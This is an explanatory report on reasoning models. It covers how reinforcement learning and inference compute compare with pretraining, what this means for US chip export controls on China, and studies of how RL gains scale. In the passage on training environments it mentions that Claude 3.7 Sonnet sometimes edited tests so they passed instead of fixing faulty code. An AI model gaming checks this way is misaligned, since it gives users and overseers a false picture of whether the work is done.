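# Reasoning models and the shift of AI compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

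## What are reasoning models, and why do they matter for chip export controls?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers a question or takes an action. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and other leading AI companies soon followed. Like all language models, reasoning models need a great deal of compute (the computation that goes into training or running a model). This compute comes from specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China.

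American officials drew up the chip export controls before reasoning models existed, when building a better model generally required a bigger training run, with more chips in one place. Reasoning models gain part of their ability from a later stage of training that works differently, and from additional compute each time someone uses them. Some analysts think this change gives Chinese developers a way around the controls, while others think it makes chips scarcer and the controls more important.

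### How developers make and run a reasoning model

A model consists of parameters, usually many billions of numbers, that determine its output for a given input. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. In the first training stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is the base model, which has learned a lot about the world but has no particular tendency to work through a problem.

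Engineers count this work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. Training costs about 6 × parameters × tokens. Generating text costs about 2 × parameters for each token. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. In training, the algorithm must also work out how to correct each parameter, which takes about four operations more. (In many recent models only a fraction of the parameters is active for any one token, and then only that fraction counts. Both rules also leave out some work that grows with the length of the text, so they understate the cost of very long answers.)

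Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. Each token the model then writes takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. A plain answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP, and an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^15, twenty times as much. The developer would have to generate three billion of the long answers to use as much compute as pretraining did.

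Reinforcement learning, the later training stage, turns a base model into a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the clearest public account, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 from a base model called V3. For an early version, R1-Zero, the company collected problems in mathematics, programming and logic with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. The program scored each rollout on whether the final answer was correct and whether the working was in the required format.

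The model learns from each rollout according to how its score compares with those of the other fifteen. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from the rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen attempts are right and only correctness counts, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason pretraining still matters.

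DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 512 rollouts in each, or more than five million rollouts in all. A single rollout could run to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. The chips generate the rollouts, at the 2-times rate, and then use them to adjust the model's parameters, at the 6-times rate. Generating rollouts is inference, the same work as answering a customer.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though DeepSeek had given it no human examples of reasoning to copy. Its written reasoning grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, because longer reasoning earned better scores. This reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so for R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand curated examples and further rounds of training.

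Once a model is trained, people use it, which is called inference. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to the employee's time on the job. More of either improves the work, but schooling is a large one-time cost, while the employer pays for extra time on every task. AI researchers use the term "test-time scaling" for improving a model's answers by using more compute during inference.

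### o1, R1 and the change of direction

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei as saying that companies mainly scaled up pretrained models from 2020 to 2023, and that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length became a new focus in 2024. Late that year, unnamed employees at the leading companies told reporters that pretraining runs much larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, had brought only modest gains. Ord suggests that a shortage of good text may be one cause.

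OpenAI had announced o1 shortly before, on 12 September. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company's existing model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems in that year's AIME, while o1 solved 74%. o1 reached 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts per problem, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Two charts showed accuracy rising as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning and as it gave the finished model longer to think. OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, which bears directly on export controls.

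OpenAI did not publish its training recipe for o1 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek published a training recipe when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Gregory Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, said the press coverage was out of proportion and judged DeepSeek's models to be level with the best American ones of the previous summer. Even so, a Chinese company had reproduced the newest American method within about four months, under chip controls that were more than two years old.

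### Why the chip controls were supposed to work

The case for the controls depends on the 6-times rule. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, would need about 475 years for the example run above. Two thousand of them would need three months. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same three months takes more than 30,000 chips. The chips must also be connected by fast links, because each handles a piece of the model or a share of the text, and after every step they must pool their results before any of them can continue. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle. A frontier model therefore required one large training cluster with thousands of top chips and fast connections, and nearly all such chips came from companies that the US could regulate.

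That made chips look like a good place to apply pressure. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, called frontier models and the hardware behind them the "chokepoint" the United States could use to keep rivals from future AI, because better models had come from ever larger training clusters. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire puts the growth in compute for frontier training runs at 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with a flat chip supply falls behind quickly.

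The official reasons were broader than this. In the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department office in charge of export licences cited China's military modernisation, weapons design, supercomputers and surveillance, with AI as one means to these ends. It required a licence for advanced AI chips going to China and told exporters to expect a refusal in most cases. The effect was to bar Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips there, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* set out soon afterwards. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is the Washington think tank where Allen works.)

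The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. According to Allen's government sources, officials expected Chinese buyers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017. Instead, Nvidia blew tiny fuses in finished A100 chips, which slowed their links without reducing their processing power. It sold these chips as the A800 and later offered a similar version of the H100 as the H800, both of which were legal to export. Former officials told Allen that the administration knew by December 2022 that these sales defeated the policy, but it did not stop them until October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s.

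The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap and stated the bureau's concern about chips that developers could use "to train frontier AI models". As the National Law Review noted, the rule dropped link speed as a test and judged chips by their total processing performance and by performance density, which is processing performance relative to chip size. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a forbidden cluster. Later changes have both tightened and loosened the limits, but the 2023 rule was still designed with a single large training run in mind.

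### What the shift might do to the controls

If that picture no longer fits, the controls may be less effective. A developer that already has a decent base model can add reinforcement learning, which for R1 took a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining, and then improve performance further by using more compute at inference. In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might perform like one trained with 10^27. Inference also doesn't require a single huge cluster, because separate data centres can handle separate requests, and this makes frontier projects harder for governments to spot. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues more generally that attempts to govern AI through compute remain "a governance of training" while capability grows outside it.

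Ord was writing about regulation in general, especially laws that apply to models over a set amount of training compute, not about China's supply of chips. He also conceded that many ways of spending more inference compute reach a plateau, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. He expected better methods to raise that ceiling, and noted that OpenAI had already shown o3, the successor to o1, using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. GovAI's summary of the same work, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says inference scaling could "potentially undermine" such thresholds, while the essay's abstract uses the word "derail". It was mostly observers of R1 who applied the argument to China. *Back to the Future*, a note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, reports that some of them thought R1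 had discredited the central premise of the controls, that limits on China's chips would secure a lasting and growing American lead.

Other analysts accept the technical change but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that demand for compute has moved without shrinking. Longer answers use more chips per customer, and reinforcement learning needs millions of rollouts before there is a product to sell. Ord makes part of the same case, arguing that someone who steals or downloads the weights of such a model still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost at the scale on which the leading models run. McGuire describes the aim of the 2022 controls as hindering China's ability to "develop or run AI models at scale", so on this account they covered inference from the start. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith, a former US official, also tied training, experiments and deployment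 to vast quantities of advanced chips.

Allen sees some merit in the claim that R1 showed the controls failing to hold China back, since A800 and H800 chips were sold there for a year. But Allen rejects the claim that high-performance AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips. The well-known low figure for DeepSeek's training cost covered only the last successful pretraining run, and left out the experiments before it, the later training stages and all the inference.

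People in this camp disagree about whether the controls work. Demand has moved to inference, but the controls may not cover the chips that do it. McGuire thinks the controls are working, while *Ban the H20*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argued that they targeted training and overlooked inference, where the new demand was. Its example was the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Nvidia cut the chip's processing power below the limit but gave it strong memory, which suits it to running models. Both McGuire and ChinaTalk think inference capacity is worth denying to China, but someone who held the contrary view of R1 could accept ChinaTalk's facts and still say that the controls had missed their target.

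Much of the dispute depends on the difference between reaching a capability once and using it at scale. If the 100-billion-parameter model discussed above makes a thousand attempts at one hard problem, with 10,000 tokens in each, it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP, about one three-millionth of its pretraining compute. Almost any developer has access to that much compute, and it is enough for some purposes, such as finding a single proof or a single flaw in an important piece of software. Answering 100 million questions a day with the same model would use as much compute as pretraining did in about 600 days if each answer has 500 tokens, or in about 30 days if each has 10,000.

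The same stock of chips can therefore be ample by one measure and far too small by the other. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* uses the first, focusing on whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory to match the American ones rather than on national totals. Rhodium Group's concern about the H20 falls under the second, because deploying models like R1 across China's economy would take massive computing power. The two measures partly overlap, because reinforcement learning and many of the experiments that precede a successful training run rely on inference. A developer may therefore need a large fleet of chips to reach the capability in the first place.

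## How much compute does reinforcement learning take beside pretraining?

In the first public figures, reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 for about a twentieth of what V3 had cost. Later figures are far higher. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, attributes about 85% of the compute behind one of its 2026 models to training that came after the base model. A developer short of chips can easily fit in a stage that adds 5% to a model's training compute, but a stage that doubles it is much harder to fit in.

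### The price of a rollout

The two rules of thumb from the previous section, 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it, can be used to estimate the compute for reinforcement learning. In one step of R1-Zero's training, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. If the average attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, the step generated about 5 million tokens. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating them took about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP. Scoring the attempts and comparing those at the same problem took almost no compute. The model then learned from all 5 million tokens, which took another 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

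Each rollout token takes about 2N floating-point operations to generate and 6N to train on, or 8N in total, where N is the number of active parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts compute the same way in experiments with small language models that play chess. It adds another 2N when a frozen older copy of the model is also run over every rollout, which some recipes do to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one.

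Training on a trillion rollout tokens from a model of V3's size takes 8 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 10^12, or about 3 × 10^23, FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, takes 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Reinforcement learning therefore takes 9% as much compute as pretraining (11% with the frozen copy). N cancels out, so for any model the ratio is 8/6 times the number of rollout tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The two stages take equal compute when the rollouts contain three quarters as many tokens as the pretraining text. For V3 that would be 11 trillion tokens, or about a billion rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, compared with the five million rollouts used to train R1-Zero.

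The actual compute can be lower or higher than 8N. Discarding the groups in which every attempt failed lowers it, because the developer generates those attempts but doesn't train on them. Training on each rollout twice doubles the 6N, and using a second language model for grading adds more inference.

Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or in chip-hours, which are what companies pay for. A chip does much less arithmetic in an hour of generating text than in an hour of pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a small model, reports that everything after pretraining and long-context training took about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6%, but only 0.6% of the FLOP.

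### What DeepSeek paid

DeepSeek has published chip-hours for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and for R1 in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. Both reports count hours on Nvidia's H800 and assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
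| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

DeepSeek's listed training costs for R1 add up to $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3. R1-Zero was trained on 512 chips for 198 hours, and R1 used the same chips for about 80 more hours. Pretraining V3 took 2,048 chips nearly two months.

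The January 2025 preprint omitted the R1 figures, which came out with the version in the journal *Nature* later that year, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. Before then, Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, two trillion tokens and $1 million, which would have been about a fifth of the cost of pretraining. The dollar estimate was more than three times the actual cost. The token estimate was further off, because R1-Zero's five million rollouts could have held at most 0.35 trillion tokens, even at the maximum permitted length. At an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, R1-Zero took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, including the frozen copy of the model. That is 0.6% of V3's pretraining by FLOP, but 3.8% by chip-hours.

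Careful people made this estimate, and it concerned the most open of the leading developers. Estimates for companies that publish less should have wider margins of error.

### From a twentieth to most of the budget

R1's low cost was typical at the time. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

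Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, another reasoning model of early 2025, took about 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's account of Nvidia's figures. That is nearly the same as R1. Nvidia built the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Reinforcement learning therefore used about 5% as many chip-hours as training the base model for DeepSeek, and less than half a percent as many for Nvidia.

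Epoch AI also estimated the compute used for reinforcement learning on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The training ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. That comes to perhaps 460 million tokens, and less than a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining compute. But Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning written by stronger ones, R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini respectively. Much of the reinforcement learning behind both models had therefore already taken place at another company, so their compute figures are a poor guide to what it takes to build the first model of a given strength.

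OpenAI has disclosed how much training compute grew between two of its reasoning models, but not the amounts. When it announced o3, it showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics contest against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not say what kind of compute this was. Epoch AI argues that it must be reinforcement learning alone, because the chart includes an early version of o1 that solves about a quarter of the problems with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that figure included pretraining, the model could hardly have solved any. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1 (a preview came out in September 2024). According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, o1, o3 and the later GPT-5 series all share one base model, GPT-4o. If so, pretraining compute stayed the same while reinforcement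 learning compute grew tenfold, and reinforcement learning's share of the total must have grown almost as fast.

Even so, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning that June as generally small beside pretraining. The first public statement that the two were level came a month later, when Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4. xAI said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, and it showed a chart with the two stages as bars of equal height. The company gave no figures in FLOP or chip-hours, so nobody outside can check how it counted.

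DeepSeek was also increasing the compute it used for post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, relative to pretraining itself, but it was less far along. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, reports that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. If pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, as it did for V3, post-training took at least 266,000, nearly twice R1's total. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in six fields, such as mathematics and agentic coding. It then trained one general model on their output and put that model through thousands of further steps. DeepSeek also named too little post-training compute as one of three reasons why open models trailed closed ones on hard tasks.

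DeepSeek increased both pretraining and reinforcement learning compute for its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 49 billion active parameters, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6-times rule, that is about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times V3's figure. A tenth of that compute would be enough for 2.5 trillion rollout tokens. This time, more than ten specialist models served as teachers, and learning from them replaced the last round of reinforcement learning. The general model still generates rollouts, and the training algorithm moves its predictions for each token toward those of the relevant specialist. With teachers of the model's own size, this takes about 10N FLOP per token: 2N for the rollout, 2N for the teacher's pass over it and 6N for the update.

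The highest shares come from Cursor. The web agency Digital Applied, citing the company's announcement, reported that Cursor trained Composer 1.5 on the same base as its predecessor with 20 times as much reinforcement learning, and that the model took more compute after pretraining than during it. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's own training as 85% of the total compute. If the other 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot had. But the 85% may include much besides reinforcement learning. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* traces the number to a launch graphic that combined "additional Composer training" with reinforcement learning, and Cursor did not split the two.

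Smaller developers still use very little compute for reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) used about 35,000 chip-hours to continue pretraining an existing model and 17,000 to fine-tune it on worked examples. The reinforcement learning run that produced the released version took 763 chip-hours, 1.4% of the total, and stopped after 40 steps, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero.

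One reason for the spread may be that reinforcement learning is worthwhile only after a certain amount of pretraining. Shen and colleagues looked for the best division of compute between the two stages at each total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. With a weak base model, the extra reinforcement learning did not make up for the pretraining it replaced. These models are tiny and only play chess, so the percentages won't carry over to frontier models, but the rise in reinforcement learning's share matches the history since R1.

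### What the cheap figures leave out

The $294,000 spent on R1 covers only the training done on top of the base model V3. A company that has to pretrain its own base model would need closer to $5.9 million for both steps. The cost depends heavily on whether another developer gives a suitable model away. Cursor downloaded its base model from Moonshot for free, and a Chinese developer can do the same.

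Failed runs and experiments are a larger omission. DeepSeek tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100 chips, before it trained R1-Zero, and its table leaves out those hours. The Indic model's ledger likewise excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much such work costs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and the paper compares that spending with the likely cost of training the models each had released. Final runs made up 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, they made up 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

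If DeepSeek's pattern was similar, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 implies between $26 million and $61 million of research compute. This estimate is rough because the three ratios have wide margins and DeepSeek may work differently. A company that follows others could skip many experiments because it already knows which ideas worked. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax's ratio fits this explanation, while Z.ai's looks much like OpenAI's.

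Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of tasks with reliable graders, which pretraining doesn't. R1-Zero trained on problems with checkable answers, which are easy to score but not always easy to find. Patel and Kourabi give the example of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, which went through one stage of reinforcement learning with fewer than 4,000 problems. Each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach. To find such problems, a developer has to generate candidates and run the model on them repeatedly, and this inference isn't included in the compute counted for the final run. Laboratories also hire people with doctorates to write questions and the marking guides that a second model uses where no program can check the answer.

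Training an agent requires both prompts and an environment in which the model can act and see results, such as a simulated computer with software to repair. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2, and for V4 it runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once on a single cluster. A badly built environment can waste the whole run, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes edited a program's tests so that they passed, instead of fixing the faulty code.

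Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, over three thousand times the published cost of R1. Part of such spending goes to people and to the ordinary processors that run most environments. A shortage of advanced AI chips does not directly limit that part, but a developer still needs the chips to generate rollouts.

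### Has reinforcement learning caught up?

A May 2025 forecast by Epoch AI analyst Josh You can now be tested. He reasoned that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, if the increase from o1 to o3 was typical, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning compute would catch up with the total "perhaps within a year". Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, because it is part of that total.

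R1's estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP is a rough starting point. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP, and The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* names xAI's Grok 3 as one of them. That is a gap of nearly 170 times, which would take seven to eleven months to close at the assumed rate. DeepSeek's later figures suggest a lower starting point. If R1-Zero took only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the gap was about thirty times wider and would take another four to seven months to close.

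The forecast has held for at least one company, xAI, by its own account. If Grok 4's pretraining was about as large as Grok 3's, and reinforcement learning matched it, then xAI was at roughly 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, well ahead of the forecast's schedule. Composer 1.5 and 2.5 are weaker evidence than their percentages suggest, because You's comparison was with the largest training runs in the world. Cursor exceeded only the pretraining compute of its own base model, and a base model can be much smaller than those runs. DeepSeek, at somewhat over 10% of pretraining seven months after the forecast, had not converged. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a split, so the forecast is plausible but unconfirmed for most of the frontier.

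The slowdown follows from arithmetic. Suppose a developer spends one unit of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold then raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. If total compute grows fourfold a year, this takes about 15 months, compared with four months for the step from o1 to o3. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, 85% of its compute budget was already in the later stages of training, which left little to shift from pretraining. Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

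Progress need not slow as much as growth in compute does. In a reply to Toby Ord, Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, though it says there is little public data. Hardly anyone outside the leading American companies knows how many rollouts they generate, how long the rollouts are, how many they discard or how fully they use their chips. Each can change the cost severalfold.

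The share of peak speed that chips reach in training matters a good deal for a country with a limited stock of them. Denain and Wu assume that this share is 15–35% in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At 10%, a reinforcement learning run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 130,000 H100s for three months. At 25%, the middle of the pretraining range, the same number of operations would need only 40% as many chips over the same period. R1 needed 512 H800s for less than two weeks.

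## How much capability does more reinforcement learning buy?

More reinforcement learning makes a model better at the kind of task it trains on, and researchers can now predict the size of the improvement fairly well. But in the experiments published so far, the gains from any one run eventually level off. Where they level off depends on the base model, the training problems and the details of the method, so compute alone does not determine how good the model becomes.

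### The S-shaped curve

Developers have long had formulas that predict the result of a large pretraining run from small ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent for reinforcement learning, in experiments using more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. The pass rate is the share of these attempts that were correct.

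When they plotted the pass rate against the logarithm of compute, it followed an S: slow at first, then steep, then nearly flat. The formula is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R is the pass rate at that point and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other three numbers come from fitting the curve to the data. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B is the steepness of the curve.

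For the longest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, the fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,909 chip-hours and a steepness of 1.70. Suppose the model starts at a pass rate of 24.5% (an invented figure, chosen to leave 40 points to gain). After 50,000 chip-hours, C_mid / C is 0.218, and 0.218^1.70 is 0.075. The model has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its possible gain, so its pass rate is 24.5 + 0.93 × 40, or 61.7%.

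| Chip-hours | Share of possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 32.9% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 43.0% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 56.6% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 61.7% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 64.5% |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours buys about 21 points. The next tenfold increase buys less than one.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the noisy first 1,500 chip-hours, and the second half landed close to it. The method also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 17 billion active parameters, where the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. The prediction depends heavily on the choice of curve. For the first half of the long run, the S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5% whether the fit started at 1,500 or 5,000 chip-hours. A power law, the usual shape for pretraining, gave 100% from the earlier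 start and 74% from the later one.

These forecasts are for problems from the same collection the model trained on. Scores on the AIME contest also rose steadily, but Khatri and colleagues did not try to determine how far the gains carry over to other kinds of problems.

### What moves the ceiling

The formula holds for one model, one set of problems and one recipe. Khatri and colleagues changed these one at a time to see which changes raised the ceiling and which only helped the model reach it sooner. The table shows the fits for their final recipe, ScaleRL, and for three changes to it.

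| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer rollouts each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, with an error margin of about 2 points, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to that ceiling. A developer that stopped after a few thousand chip-hours would have concluded that both changes were mistakes. The larger model had a higher ceiling and also learned with less compute, passing the small model's best result with a sixth of the compute.

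Some software changes also raised the ceiling, including changes to the loss function (the rule that converts scores into changes to the parameters) and to numerical precision. In these experiments, typically 64 of 80 chips generated rollouts while the other 16 updated the model. The two groups ran different software, so they computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The learning rule compares those probabilities and is very sensitive to the mismatch. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%.

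Other choices, such as how to average over rollouts, how to normalise their scores and whether the generating chips pause while the model updates, mainly affected speed. The evidence doesn't cleanly separate these from the choices that affect the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and reversed one software choice at a time, nearly every version reached about the same ceiling, including the one with the older loss function. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), which draws on these results and later ones, lists loss design among the choices that affect speed, and training data, grader quality and model architecture among the factors that can change the ceiling.

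ScaleRL also reached a higher ceiling than the four published recipes that Khatri and colleagues compared it with. One was their version of DeepSeek's method, which became unstable after 6,000 chip-hours as more rollouts reached the length limit. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Developers with few chips can't easily run the large experiments needed to discover this, but they can now read the ScaleRL recipe for free.

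### Larger models learn faster, with falling returns

Llama 4 Scout's result suggests that a given amount of reinforcement learning buys more for a larger model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this on seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems and the same learning algorithm as R1. They tracked the failure rate L, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, and found that it falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

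log L = E − k × log C, where k = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

N is the number of parameters, and k measures how quickly the model learns. As N rises, k rises too, but it can never exceed K_max. In one of the fits by Tan and colleagues, for the base models, K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion. For the 7-billion-parameter model, k is then 0.047, so ten times the compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^−0.047, a cut of about 10%. The same increase cuts failures by about 20% at 32 billion parameters and 23% at 72 billion. By this formula, a tenfold increase in compute could not cut failures by more than about 27% for any Qwen2.5 model, however large.

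Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model was even ahead of the 72-billion one at equal compute, because each of its steps needs less compute and it can take more of them. The family of base model matters as well as its size. Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, followed the same formula with a lower limit. Ten times the compute could cut their failures by less than a fifth at most, compared with about a quarter for the matching Qwen models.

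The straight line in Tan and colleagues' results may be consistent with the ceiling Khatri and colleagues report, even though a straight line has no ceiling. Tan's runs used at most about 10^20 FLOP, perhaps a two-hundredth of what R1-Zero took, and probably cover only the steep part of the S. Tan and colleagues report in an appendix that an S-shaped formula also fits their data well.

The models trained on mathematics improved on other mathematics tests, from school exercises to AIME. They barely improved at programming or science questions, and some of the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning on one subject therefore improves ability mostly in that subject, so a developer that wants a general model must train it on many. Going through a small set of problems 25 times worked about as well as using fresh problems for the same number of steps, but 100 times was too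 many.

The capability gained also depends on how a developer divides its compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this using about 120,000 chip-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, again in mathematics. The total number of rollouts is the number of problems per step, times the attempts per problem, times the number of steps. With 32 problems per step, a million rollouts allow about 3,900 steps with 8 attempts per problem, or 61 steps with 512.

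With small budgets, few attempts and many steps worked best. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off, at 512 for problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time; 2,048 attempts did no better. For problems that it solved at most one time in 16, the best number was lower, because a large share of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved. With a training set of 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number was 256, and more attempts made the results worse.

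All three studies trained language models that were small or medium-sized by frontier standards, mostly on mathematics. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper from October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues instead trained small neural networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Raw game scores were hard to extrapolate, so they had pairs of networks play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and computed Elo ratings from the results, as in chess.

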